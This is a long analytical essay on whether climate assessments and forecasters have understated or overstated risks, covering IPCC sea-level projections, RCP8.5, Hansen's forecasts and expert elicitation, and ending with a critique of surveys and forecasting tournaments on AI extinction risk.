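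where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.5 watts of forcing, but the real world had 0.4°C from 1.0 watt. The projection was 50% too warm, yet both calculations give 1.48°C. The modeller understood the climate and overestimated the emissions.

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, two were too sensitive and one was not sensitive enough. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. The projection in the IPCC's 1990 report, which Brysse and colleagues concede was too high, passes both tests, although its projected forcing grew 55% faster than actual forcing.

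The test is fairly lenient because confidence intervals are wide for short, noisy periods, so a poor projection could pass. Rahmstorf and colleagues describe Wallace Broecker's 1975 forecast as an overestimate, because it implied 0.68°C of warming between 1980 and 2010 and the observed trend was 0.48°C. Hausfather and colleagues scored it from 1975, allowed for uncertainty, and count it as consistent with observations. The 17 projections are also not independent. Five come from two papers led by James Hansen, and some were deliberately extreme scenarios.

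A government deciding how high to build a sea wall needs an accurate temperature projection, so errors about emissions matter to it as well. Most of the historical projections overestimated future carbon dioxide concentrations, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Brysse and colleagues had cited emissions near the top of the IPCC's scenarios as a sign that scientists underestimate, but that evidence covered only about a decade, when emissions were growing fast.

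### A glacier date and a high-emission scenario

The best-known exaggeration in an IPCC report is the 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many of those glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt so quickly. The claim appeared in the volume on the impacts of climate change, whose authors had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article quoting a glaciologist. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that its authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

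*Climate change prediction* appeared almost three years later and does not mention the episode. It concentrates on the IPCC's volumes on physical science, where glaciologists would have been much more likely to catch the mistake. That focus is reasonable, but the finding of "no evidence" of exaggerated IPCC predictions therefore applies only to the studies the paper examined.

The error does not show that the panel's agreement rules inflate risks. The date appeared in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages, and not in the summary that governments approved line by line. The claim seems to have got through because too few people with the right expertise debated it. However, it came from an advocacy group and overstated the risk, as one would expect from such a source.

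The dispute over RCP8.5 matters more because it affects thousands of studies. RCP8.5 is a scenario, published in 2011, in which greenhouse gases and other human influences add 8.5 watts of forcing per square metre by 2100. It was the highest of the four pathways that modellers used as standard inputs, but many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies.

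Climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that it was misleading to present the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as business as usual, since reaching its emissions would generally require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total emissions since 2005 had closely followed RCP8.5, and that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Both points can be true because the scenarios differ little in their early decades, but the objection is much stronger for studies of 2100.

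Critics of RCP8.5 as a likely future have largely won the argument. In its 2021 report, the IPCC considered emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, unlikely given developments in the energy sector. The designers of the scenarios for the next generation of climate models judged those levels implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions, and their new high scenario has lower emissions. A very high scenario still has scientific uses, such as making the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variation. The real climate could also respond more strongly to emissions than models project.

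RCP8.5 described what would follow if emissions were very high, and that description may have been accurate. The exaggeration came from treating an extreme emissions scenario as the expected one. A drug company can mislead in a similar way by running a careful trial against a badly chosen competitor. The same problem can also affect an honest effort to show the worst case. The IPCC's dashed line for ice-sheet collapse assumes SSP5-8.5, so it combines unlikely ice-sheet behaviour with emissions that scenario designers no longer find plausible.

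### James Hansen's forecasts

James Hansen, a former head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, is one of the few prominent campaigners with decades of forecasts that can be checked. He testified to the US Congress about global warming in 1988, was arrested at protests against coal mining and an oil pipeline from 2009 onwards, and left NASA in 2013 to spend more time on activism.

Hansen's early forecasts were too low in one case and too high in another. A 1981 paper projected between 0.28°C and 0.45°C of warming from 1980 to 2010, slightly below the 0.48°C trend that Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated. One of its scenarios had the highest score of all 17 projections for warming over time. In 1988, Hansen and colleagues published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred.

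Most of that error came from the assumed emissions. Forcing in Scenario B grew 27% faster than in reality, largely because the scenario included too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial gases that governments restricted under a treaty to protect the ozone layer. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty. A few more percentage points come from comparing the model's air temperatures with measurements that use water temperatures over the sea. One of the scorers, Gavin Schmidt, works at Hansen's former institute, but the team published its code and data, so sceptics can check the result.

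Hansen made these forecasts before the protests, so they provide little evidence about whether campaigning distorts judgement. They are evidence, though, against the idea that people who later become campaigners always predicted the worst.

Hansen published his paper on "scientific reticence" in 2007, closer to his activist years. He argued that scientists were playing down the danger from melting ice sheets because they feared raising a false alarm more than they feared warning too late. He illustrated the danger with a calculation in which ice sheets add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and their contribution doubles every decade, reaching a total of about 5 metres by 2095. Hansen offered this as an example, not a forecast, but the next ten years should show whether anything like it is happening. Between 2025 and 2035, the ice sheets alone would have to add 4 millimetres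 a year, almost as much as all sources together added each year in the decade to 2023.

In 2023, Hansen and colleagues predicted that warming after 2010 would speed up from 0.18°C per decade to at least 0.27°C, mainly because cleaner air contains fewer particles that reflect sunlight. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 4.8°C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. The climate scientist Michael Mann, who also campaigns for climate action, replied that warming was steady and in line with model projections. Hausfather argued in 2024 that warming had probably accelerated, but by about as much as the latest models projected. Grant Foster and Rahmstorf have since removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record and found significantly faster warming after about 2015.

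Hansen now looks closer to the truth than Mann on whether warming has sped up. The higher estimate of the climate's sensitivity is still in dispute. The sea-ice pause is slight evidence against very high sensitivity, since the two models that could not reproduce it in England and colleagues' study are both unusually sensitive. But acceleration alone can't settle the dispute, because falling pollution could speed up warming even if the climate had average sensitivity.

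### From wrong forecasts to biased forecasters

A forecast can turn out too low even if no one preferred a low number. Scientists in 1996 missed much of the melting from ice sheets because they did not know how the ocean wears the ice away. A model without that process would have produced the same figure whether the scientist using it was cautious or reckless. Restraint could still explain why an expert reports the model's figure without adding an estimate for what it omits, but the size of the error alone is not enough to tell whether restraint or ignorance caused it.

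The underestimates also shouldn't be counted as many separate pieces of evidence, because several of them may come from one or two mistakes about physics. Water expands as it warms, so an ocean that absorbs more heat than expected will also rise faster than expected, and faster melting of ice sheets raises it further. If six forecasts were unrelated and each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all six being too low would be 1 in 64, but the chance is higher when forecasts share the same mistake.

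The norms that Brysse and colleagues blame should also have affected projections of global temperature, which are politically charged, but those projections have not run consistently too high or too low. Perhaps scientists have more room for restraint when deciding whether to include a poorly understood process than when established models produce a figure. That would be consistent with the ice sheet and permafrost projections, but it is a narrower claim than the one Brysse and colleagues made, and they did not test it.

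Leaving out a dramatic possibility can also be right. Critics complain that the IPCC did little with an experiment that gave a nearly 5% chance of more than 8°C of eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. By 2021, better evidence had led the IPCC to put the very likely range for that warming at 2°C to 5°C.

The most direct evidence about the scientists themselves comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC published. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. If they are right, scientists published something milder than they believed, as the least drama hypothesis requires. But these are two people's recollections, and nobody had recorded the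 private estimates beforehand.

Oreskes, Oppenheimer and others later studied assessments of acid rain, the ozone hole and the West Antarctic ice sheet, and found a similar pattern. In *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, published in Scientific American, they attribute it partly to scientists feeling that they need to speak with one voice. They add that not every underestimate has this cause and that consensus does not always make a report conservative. Scientists also face pressure to sound more alarmed. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough, but several writers have since repeated Hansen's complaint about scientific reticence, including Spratt (2025) in *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?*

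| Forecast or practice | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC sea-level projections of 2001 and 2007 | Sea rose 60% faster than the best estimate, 1993–2011 | Understated |
| IPCC sea-level projection of 1996 | 9 cm over 30 years against almost 8 cm projected | Roughly accurate in total, ice sheets understated |
| Models of September sea ice | Faster loss than in most models to 2011, then a pause within their range | Understated when scored in 2012, unclear now |
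| Global temperature, 17 projections | Ten consistent, four too warm, three too cool | Accurate overall |
| Hansen's 1988 Scenario B | About a third less warming than projected | Overstated, mainly through emissions |
| Ice-free Arctic summer before 2020 | Did not occur | Overstated |
| Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035 | IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010 | Overstated |
| RCP8.5 as "business as usual" | Scenario designers now judge its emissions implausible | Overstated |

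Most of the understatements concern ice, where scientists lacked a model they trusted and left out what they could not calculate. Most of the overstatements came from assumptions about emissions or from claims that did not represent the view of the wider field. Climate science as a whole has not leaned consistently towards alarm or reassurance, so its record provides no general correction factor for readers to apply to an expert panel's estimate.

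## Case studies of how climate panels reached their numbers

To find out whether caution or ignorance made a forecast too low, some researchers have read the drafts and archives of environmental assessments and interviewed the scientists who wrote them. They studied in most detail why the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range left out faster ice loss from West Antarctica, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

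### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments nominate scientists, who work in chapter teams to assess published research and are not supposed to do new research for the report. In the 2007 volume on physical science, 152 lead authors from more than 30 countries wrote the chapters. More than 650 experts, along with governments, sent over 30,000 comments on the drafts in two rounds of review. The authors still have a good deal of power over the result. Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discerning Experts*, a book on environmental assessments, that no journal editor can reject the chapter.

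Authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. They also grade their confidence in each finding. Since 2010, that grade has depended on how much evidence there is and how much experts agree. A divided team can therefore publish a number and mark it "low confidence" instead of leaving it out.

Government officials then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors in the room, and must all accept it, as officials from 113 governments did in 2007. They do not edit the chapters this way.

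Consensus pressure can come from fellow scientists during drafting or from governments at the end. *Discerning Experts* describes a clear example of official pressure from 1975, before the IPCC existed. Scientists working for the US Department of Transportation concluded that exhaust from a large fleet of supersonic airliners would seriously threaten the ozone layer. The department's officials wrote an executive summary that focused on a fleet of about 30 aircraft, whose effect would be negligible. The scientists objected, but the summary had already damaged their credibility.

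### The ice missing from the 2007 range

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock far below sea level, which could make it unstable. In 2001 the IPCC reported wide agreement that the ice sheet was very unlikely to raise sea level substantially before 2100. In models, it raised sea level by up to 3 metres over the next thousand years, but this result depended heavily on the models' assumptions.

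New observations undermined this view while scientists were writing the next report. Satellite measurements suggested that Antarctica was losing ice, although models had predicted that extra snowfall would make the ice sheet grow slightly. On the Antarctic Peninsula, a large section of the floating Larsen B ice shelf disintegrated between 31 January and 5 March 2002. The glaciers behind it then flowed faster, apparently because the shelf was no longer holding them back. The ice-sheet models of the time could not simulate the collapse or the loss of support for the glaciers.

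The authors now distrusted their models but had no better ones. For their range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise, they assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003. When reviewers objected, they added an illustration, near the end of drafting, of what would happen if the flow increased in proportion to global temperature. The upper ends of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres, taking the highest figure to between 69 and 79. They wrote that they could not exclude larger values and did not know enough to give an upper bound. They dropped the thousand-year figure for West Antarctica.

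The authors disclosed the omission in the table of projections, which they labelled "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". A glaciologist would have understood the label, but an official planning a sea wall might not have realised that the missing process could add about as much to sea level rise as all the others combined.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the IPCC authors gave no number. The IPCC authors agreed that the new data were the main reason. But the IPCC had also abolished the separate chapter on sea level and split the subject among four chapters, so different teams dealt with the ice sheet's past, present and future. The scientists with the most worrying observations mostly did not make the projections.

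The projection team's preference for models that simulate physical processes also influenced its numbers. The team turned down Rahmstorf's rival method because it extrapolates from past sea levels. The team for the next report rejected it again for the same reason, although Rahmstorf had by then published it in peer-reviewed journals.

There is little evidence that anyone in this case pressed a colleague to play down the danger. O'Reilly and her co-authors report that their interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Governments don't seem to have forced the omission either, and at least one wanted a more alarming number than the scientists would give. During the approval meeting on 31 January 2007, a Dutch delegate urged two authors to indicate how high the sea might rise if the ice sheets melted faster. By the delegate's account, the authors would agree only to a sentence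 explaining that they could not give an upper limit, and every delegation accepted it.

*Discerning Experts* shares three authors with the 2012 paper but puts more weight on the role of consensus. It argues that scientists wanted to send policymakers a clear message, so they settled on the least that everyone could accept. Nearly all of them thought the ice sheet would lose most of its ice in the very long run if warming continued, but they disagreed about whether this could start soon. The position they agreed on was therefore reassuring about the present century, though the book concedes that in another case the agreed position could be alarming.

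The two accounts are compatible if the authors already assumed that a number needs broad agreement before it can go in the report, because then nobody had to pressure them. But the IPCC didn't impose that standard on every team. In the same assessment, the scientists who estimated how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles published the full spread of conflicting results. Another volume gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level, with a confidence level. The ice-sheet authors could have done the same, so the IPCC's general wish for consensus can't fully explain why they didn't.

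### The dispute over 59 centimetres

A few months after the report appeared, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed the IPCC to establish agreement on the basics. Emphasizing consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. The new report gave a narrower range for sea-level rise and a lower maximum than the 2001 report, even though scientists had just learned that they understood ice sheets less well than they had thought.

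Their complaint also covered the IPCC's estimates of how warming releases carbon from soils and oceans, which relied on models that shared assumptions and omitted permafrost. They also criticized its estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, which came mostly from models in which climate policy does not spur new technology. That assumption would tend to make the cuts look too expensive. A premature consensus can therefore distort estimates of a remedy's cost as well as estimates of a danger. They proposed shorter reports on particular risks, perhaps by competing teams, and a full assessment no more than once a decade.

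Solomon, Alley and three other scientists who had led or written the 2007 report replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that several of these statements were misleading, and pointed to the written caveats in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that readers notice numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications around them, and that people frequently cited 59 centimetres as the maximum without any qualification.

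Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Solomon and colleagues were defending their own work, and Michael Oppenheimer had also taken part in the 2007 assessment, after working for two decades at the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. They hardly disagreed on the facts, since both accepted that the number left something out and that this was stated in the text. It was still unclear how readers had understood the number, and a test on a few dozen officials would have answered that better than letters to a journal could.

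The critics' own caveats were also largely lost in summary. A post on the environmental news site Grist, written for a project of an American political advocacy group, summarised their central argument as a finding that the consensus "most likely underestimates" future climate impacts. In the passages it reprinted, the critics were more careful, arguing that consensus may leave out extreme possibilities and that projections from incomplete models may be too low.

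### Acid rain and ozone

*Discerning Experts* also covers assessments of acid rain and the ozone layer. In these cases, the reassuring choices came more from definitions and gaps in knowledge than from a search for agreement.

The US National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program ran for ten years in its first phase and cost nearly $600 million. The executive summary of its 1987 interim report counted a lake as acidic only if its pH was below 5. Canadian scientists used a threshold of 6, which is a tenth as acidic, because they had seen biological damage at that level. The American definition excluded many damaged lakes without anyone disputing a measurement. The program's scientists had a reason for using it, because they had found little damage in slightly acidic water, but they also worked for an administration hostile to regulation.

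Smaller panels sometimes did their own analysis as well as reviewing published research. In 1983 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, considered whether cutting sulphur emissions would reduce acid rain proportionally. The published research was thin, so the panel made its own rough analysis and concluded that it would over large regions. Philanthropists funded the panel, which had a tight deadline. The federal acid rain programme preferred to build a detailed computer model, which it had not finished when Congress legislated in 1990.

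An international ozone assessment in 1986 mentioned that chemical reactions on tiny airborne particles might destroy ozone, but treated them as unimportant. These reactions turned out to be essential to the Antarctic ozone hole. Most atmospheric chemists studied the air over populated regions and didn't know that the polar stratosphere contains clouds of such particles. Oppenheimer and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the assessment erred on the side of least drama or judged the available evidence soundly. Assessors were bolder after the hole appeared. No model could yet predict future losses, so in 1990 and 1992 they adapted measures that chemists had designed to compare pollutants.

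The ozone assessments also raised the question of whether to include advocates. Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who discovered the threat to the ozone layer, publicly called for controls on the chemicals responsible. Some colleagues feared that an assessment would look biased if he took part. *Discerning Experts* finds little evidence to justify that fear and warns that panels lose knowledge when they exclude outspoken experts.

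The interviews do show that assessors wanted to speak with one voice. Academics win attention by disagreeing with prominent colleagues, but assessors worry that visible dissent would make their findings look like opinion. Many were also anxious to stay out of policy because they believed this protected their credibility. Oppenheimer and colleagues doubt that it does, since critics attacked several climate scientists who had never advocated a policy.

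These cases can't show how often panels understate a risk. The researchers chose subjects they already knew, and they acknowledge an American slant and don't claim their cases are typical. Four of the book's seven authors had also written the paper that proposed least drama. Someone who picked the Himalayan glacier date and RCP8.5 could have written a book about exaggeration. The interviews do show how panels came to leave out a number, for example because of a chapter plan or a distrust of simple models. Estimating a frequency would require a random sample of assessments, chosen without regard to how their forecasts turned out.

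### Asking experts one by one

Estimates made without a committee are not necessarily better. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that the sea would rise by between 144.4 and 216.6 centimetres by 2100. Its assessors could not calculate how fast ice would melt, so they assumed that melting would add either as much as the expansion of warming water or twice as much. Both totals imply 72.2 centimetres of expansion, multiplied by two or by three. Reporting the totals to a tenth of a centimetre made a guess look like a measurement. The Reagan administration dismissed the report as alarmist.

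Structured expert elicitation is a more disciplined way to get numbers that models can't supply. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used it in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asking 22 specialists to estimate future ice losses from Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. The experts also answer test questions from their field whose true answers the organisers can find, and those who do well get more weight.

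The method, which the co-author Roger Cooke developed, scores two things. One is whether the true answers fall where they should. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5% of them fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. If p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ are the shares an expert actually achieves on N questions, the score is

probability that χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

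where χ² is a standard statistical distribution, here with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck.

On a set of 16 questions, an expert scores 0.99 if one true answer falls below the expert's range, one falls above it and seven fall in each of the two middle intervals. An overconfident expert with four true answers in each of the four intervals scores 0.001, because half the answers fall outside a range that should miss only one in ten.

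The other score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a wide one. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration usually has much more effect on the weights because it varies much more between experts. The organisers then use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions, so no expert has to accept another's number.

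The table gives the elicitation's results for 2100 next to the IPCC's 2013 projection for its highest-emission scenario. The elicitation assumed 5°C of warming. All figures are total sea-level rise in centimetres.

| Estimate | Median | 17th–83rd percentile | 5th–95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | 74 | 52–98 | Not given |
| Bamber and colleagues | 111 | 79–174 | 62–238 |

The experts' median for the ice sheets alone was 51 centimetres, and their 95th percentile was 178 centimetres. With 2°C of warming, the median was 26 centimetres and the 95th percentile was 81 centimetres.

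Bamber and colleagues stress that their 90% range includes a rise of more than 2 metres, more than twice the IPCC's upper value of 98 centimetres. But their 2 metres is the 95th percentile, while the IPCC's figure is the top of a "likely" range, which leaves up to about a one-in-six chance of a higher rise. At the 83rd percentile in both, the gap is smaller but still large, at 174 centimetres against 98, a ratio of about 1.8.

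The elicited median is about 50% higher than the IPCC's, a gap that the IPCC's procedure could not have produced just by trimming the tail, since that would have left the medians similar. Part of the gap must come from the dates of the two exercises, 2013 and 2018. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published an influential model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, so that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Experts who had read it would have given higher figures in 2018 than in 2013, whether they sat on a panel or answered alone.

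The test questions are weak evidence that the experts' upper-tail estimates are reliable. With 16 questions, even a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have fewer than one true answer fall above their 95th percentile. Skill at estimating recent snowfall or ice loss also may not carry over to a collapse that no scientist has observed. And averaging distributions, by design, keeps a minority's high estimates in the combined result. If one expert with a fifth of the weight gives a 50% chance to a rise of more than 2 metres and all the others give it no chance, the combined chance is 10%, which puts the 95th percentile above 2 metres.

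Later research has weakened the case for the most extreme outcomes. A Dartmouth College team used high-resolution models to argue that the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica is highly unlikely to collapse rapidly this century, according to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024). Lipscomb and co-authors (2025) say an influential projection of rapid Antarctic retreat was not yet solid enough for planners to act on. They warn of "whiplash" if officials build for one estimate and scientists then withdraw it.

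The elicitation's wide tail is best read as a record of what specialists feared in 2018. It gave governments useful information that the 2007 report had left out, even if the fear came partly from one new model. It does not measure how much the IPCC had suppressed, because IPCC authors gave no such private estimates while drafting.

### Showing the worst case without agreeing on it

In its 2013 report, the IPCC included a projection of faster Antarctic ice flow for the first time. This and other changes made its estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 about 60% higher than in 2007. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 for very high emissions, but said it could not rule out a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" (quoted in RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*, 2021). It drew partly on Bamber's elicitation for these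 higher figures and marked them "low confidence".

Clase's *New Study Unveils the Human and Scientific Dimensions of IPCC Sea Level Rise Projections* reports that Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer attended all four meetings of the lead authors and conducted 71 interviews, covering all 18 lead authors of the chapter responsible. The lead authors disagreed strongly about the new Antarctic research. Scientists can ordinarily wait for more evidence, but the lead authors had a deadline. They agreed to present the extreme outcome as a "storyline", a plausible course of events with no precise probability, and drew a detailed graph for scientists and a simpler one for policymakers.

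That solution needed much less agreement than a shared estimate would have, because a sceptic could accept that scientists had not ruled out 2 metres and a worried colleague could get the number into the summary. But readers cannot tell whether "low likelihood" means one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and those would justify very different sea walls. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023), some of whose authors helped write the 2021 chapter, found that IPCC reports had often described such uncertainty in oversimplified or confusing ways, which could lead policymakers to underestimate the possible rise.

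*Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), from ICCI, a group that campaigns to protect the world's ice, promotes an April 2026 paper on planning for at least a metre of rise this century. It calls it essential that the next IPCC assessment continue to show such extreme risks. The next report's authors may therefore have to justify removing a high number, whereas in 2007 the authors had to justify including one.

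## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI risk

Nobody can yet check long-range estimates of AI risk against what happened, the way climate scientists checked old projections of sea level. Researchers have collected many such estimates, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero. Estimates that far apart cannot all be close to right, but the spread alone doesn't show which are wrong.

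Experts disagreed about the danger of AI decades before anyone campaigned about it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Campaigning therefore cannot have created the disagreement, though it may have widened it since.

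### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In *Scientific American*, critics attacked the survey's funding links and wording. The answers date from October 2023, so they record what researchers thought before the three years of very fast progress that followed.

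The median respondent put the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. The lower half of respondents all answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, and the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The mean therefore mostly reflects the answers of the more worried half.

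Grace and colleagues randomly gave other respondents a narrower question, which counted only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Every such catastrophe would also count under the broader question, so the narrower answer should be lower or the same. Instead, the median doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 19.4%. The difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had the same reversal. The wording of the question can therefore double the median without any change in respondents' views about AI, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

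Wording had even larger effects elsewhere. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the wording, with much lower estimates when the question included example odds of rare events. Effects this large would make a modest bias from advocacy hard to detect.

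About 55% of the respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet most respondents put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5% or more.

According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, Katja Grace ran it again in 2024, but the results had not yet been released as of October 2025.

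### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 replied, and their mean answer to the main extinction question was 16.2%. If the other 85% would have given a mean of 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would be 6.7%, and if they would have given 25%, it would be 23.7%.

Grace and colleagues tried to keep opinion from affecting who took part by describing the topic vaguely and offering $50. They also compared samples of people who replied and people who did not, and found that researchers in industry were 61% as likely as average to reply and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. These gaps probably matter little, since industry and academia both had a median of 5% for extinction. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. Respondents who had studied there had a higher median, 10%, so correcting for that would, if anything, raise the overall estimate.

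However, that comparison cannot show whether people's opinions affected who responded. Two professors with the same employer and citation count may differ in whether they think questions about superhuman machines are worth answering.

Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, shows how much response rates can matter. Two of the four groups they invited had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Those two groups replied at rates of 49% and 65%, and gave mean probabilities of 18% and 24% that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. Members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI authors replied at rates of 10% and 29%, and gave 6% and 8%. The published average for all respondents was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, would lower it to about 12%.

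Some people refused on principle to take the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI research, had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences. He told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided, and that even writing the questionnaire was a waste of time.

To address the worry that non-respondents expected AI to arrive later, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three replied. The two from the most-cited list expected human-level AI sooner than their group's average, while the third expected it later than their group's median but sooner than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

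Three replies would be weak evidence even if they came from a random sample of the people who had stayed silent. If 60% of those people were sceptics, three random picks would include no sceptics about 6% of the time. The three were also self-selected, since they were the ones who agreed to respond after a polite email. The 25 who still refused may have included everyone who felt as Dreyfus did. The check also compared only predicted dates, so it could not show whether non-respondents were less worried about harm.

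### Knowledge and concern

If safety researchers are more worried because they know more, a panel would be wrong to treat their worry as bias. Field, whose survey found a large gap between safety researchers and other AI experts, also asked respondents how well they knew various technical terms. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term.

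These answers and the correlation of −0.23 for "instrumental convergence" fit Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, but they could also arise because concerned people seek that literature out. The correlation is weak and accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

A few safety researchers may account for most of the correlation between familiarity and opinion. The averages Field published for this group are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven respondents. Suppose those seven scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. Their known difference in opinion would then produce a correlation of about −0.16, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

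The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. A sceptic could therefore reverse Field's explanation and say that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how AI systems are built.

Grace and colleagues had the same problem in their much larger sample. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. They noted that more thought should improve a prediction, but also that people may think about a topic because it already worries them. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, but asking the same people repeatedly would help by showing whether the thinking or the worry came first.

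### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether argument would bring people's views closer together. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October. The participants were 89 experts on existential risks, only some of whom specialised in AI, and 80 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The rewards encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people more accurate.

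The tournament distinguished extinction from "catastrophe", which the institute's research director defines in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, an online reference page, gives the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

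Months of debate in the tournament barely narrowed the gap. The forecasters had arguments for their positions, and no rule required them to agree on a number. In the experiments where people moved towards one another within minutes, the participants were mostly guessing quantities they knew little about.

Either group could be biased. People who expect AI to be very dangerous have more reason to specialise in it, so the AI experts may have been unusually worried before they knew much about it. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolve within a few years, for which predicting little change is usually right. That habit could lead them to underestimate something unprecedented.

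The people who stayed may also have differed from those who left. About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If experts who found the exercise far-fetched were more likely to leave, the median risk estimate among those who remained would be higher than the whole field's. The effect could go either way if the experts who left were mostly busy people with little to gain by staying.

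Accuracy on near-term questions does not settle whether superforecasters or experts are more reliable on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, although the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more.

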